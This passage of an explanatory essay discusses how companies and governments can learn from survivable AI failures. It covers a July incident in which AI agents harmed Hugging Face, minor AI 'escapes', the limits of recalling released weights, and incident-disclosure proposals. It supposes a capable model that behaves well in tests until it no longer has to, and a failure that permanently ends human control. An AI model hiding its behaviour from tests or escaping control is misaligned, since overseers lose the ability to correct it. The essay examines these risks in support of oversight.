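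The July failure was a good one to learn from because the companies survived it, people noticed it, and investigators could examine what the agents had done. Hugging Face, as the victim, also had its own reasons to find out what had happened. A dangerous failure inside one company's own systems might have no outside victim with a reason to investigate. The staff of Compound 19 could hide their anthrax release partly because the people it harmed didn't know where the disease had come from.

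People can draw the wrong lesson from even a well-investigated failure if it does little harm. AI companies could treat each minor escape as proof that they can contain the next, much as shuttle engineers grew used to damaged seals. Jackson is more hopeful and sees accidents that do little harm as part of learning to use a new technology. Which of these happens depends on whether a company changes its limits after an incident or only fixes the specific flaw.

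Companies can correct some AI faults far faster than Sandia could refit old bombs. A firm that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it for every customer the same day. But if people have already downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall the copies, and the same flaw may be present in thousands of places.

Nobody could learn in time from a failure that permanently ended human control. Engels and colleagues write that people may get only one chance to control the first superhuman systems. Smaller failures could help people prepare, but only if they have the same causes as the larger one. Engineers could not have predicted the parachute failure that killed Komarov from the successful drop tests before Soyuz 1. A capable model could make failures even harder to predict from tests by behaving well until it no longer had to.

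In the meantime, governments could make sure they hear about survivable failures. On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Disclosure and independent checks depend on each other. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and Soviet officers hid the Sverdlovsk accident even from people in their own government.
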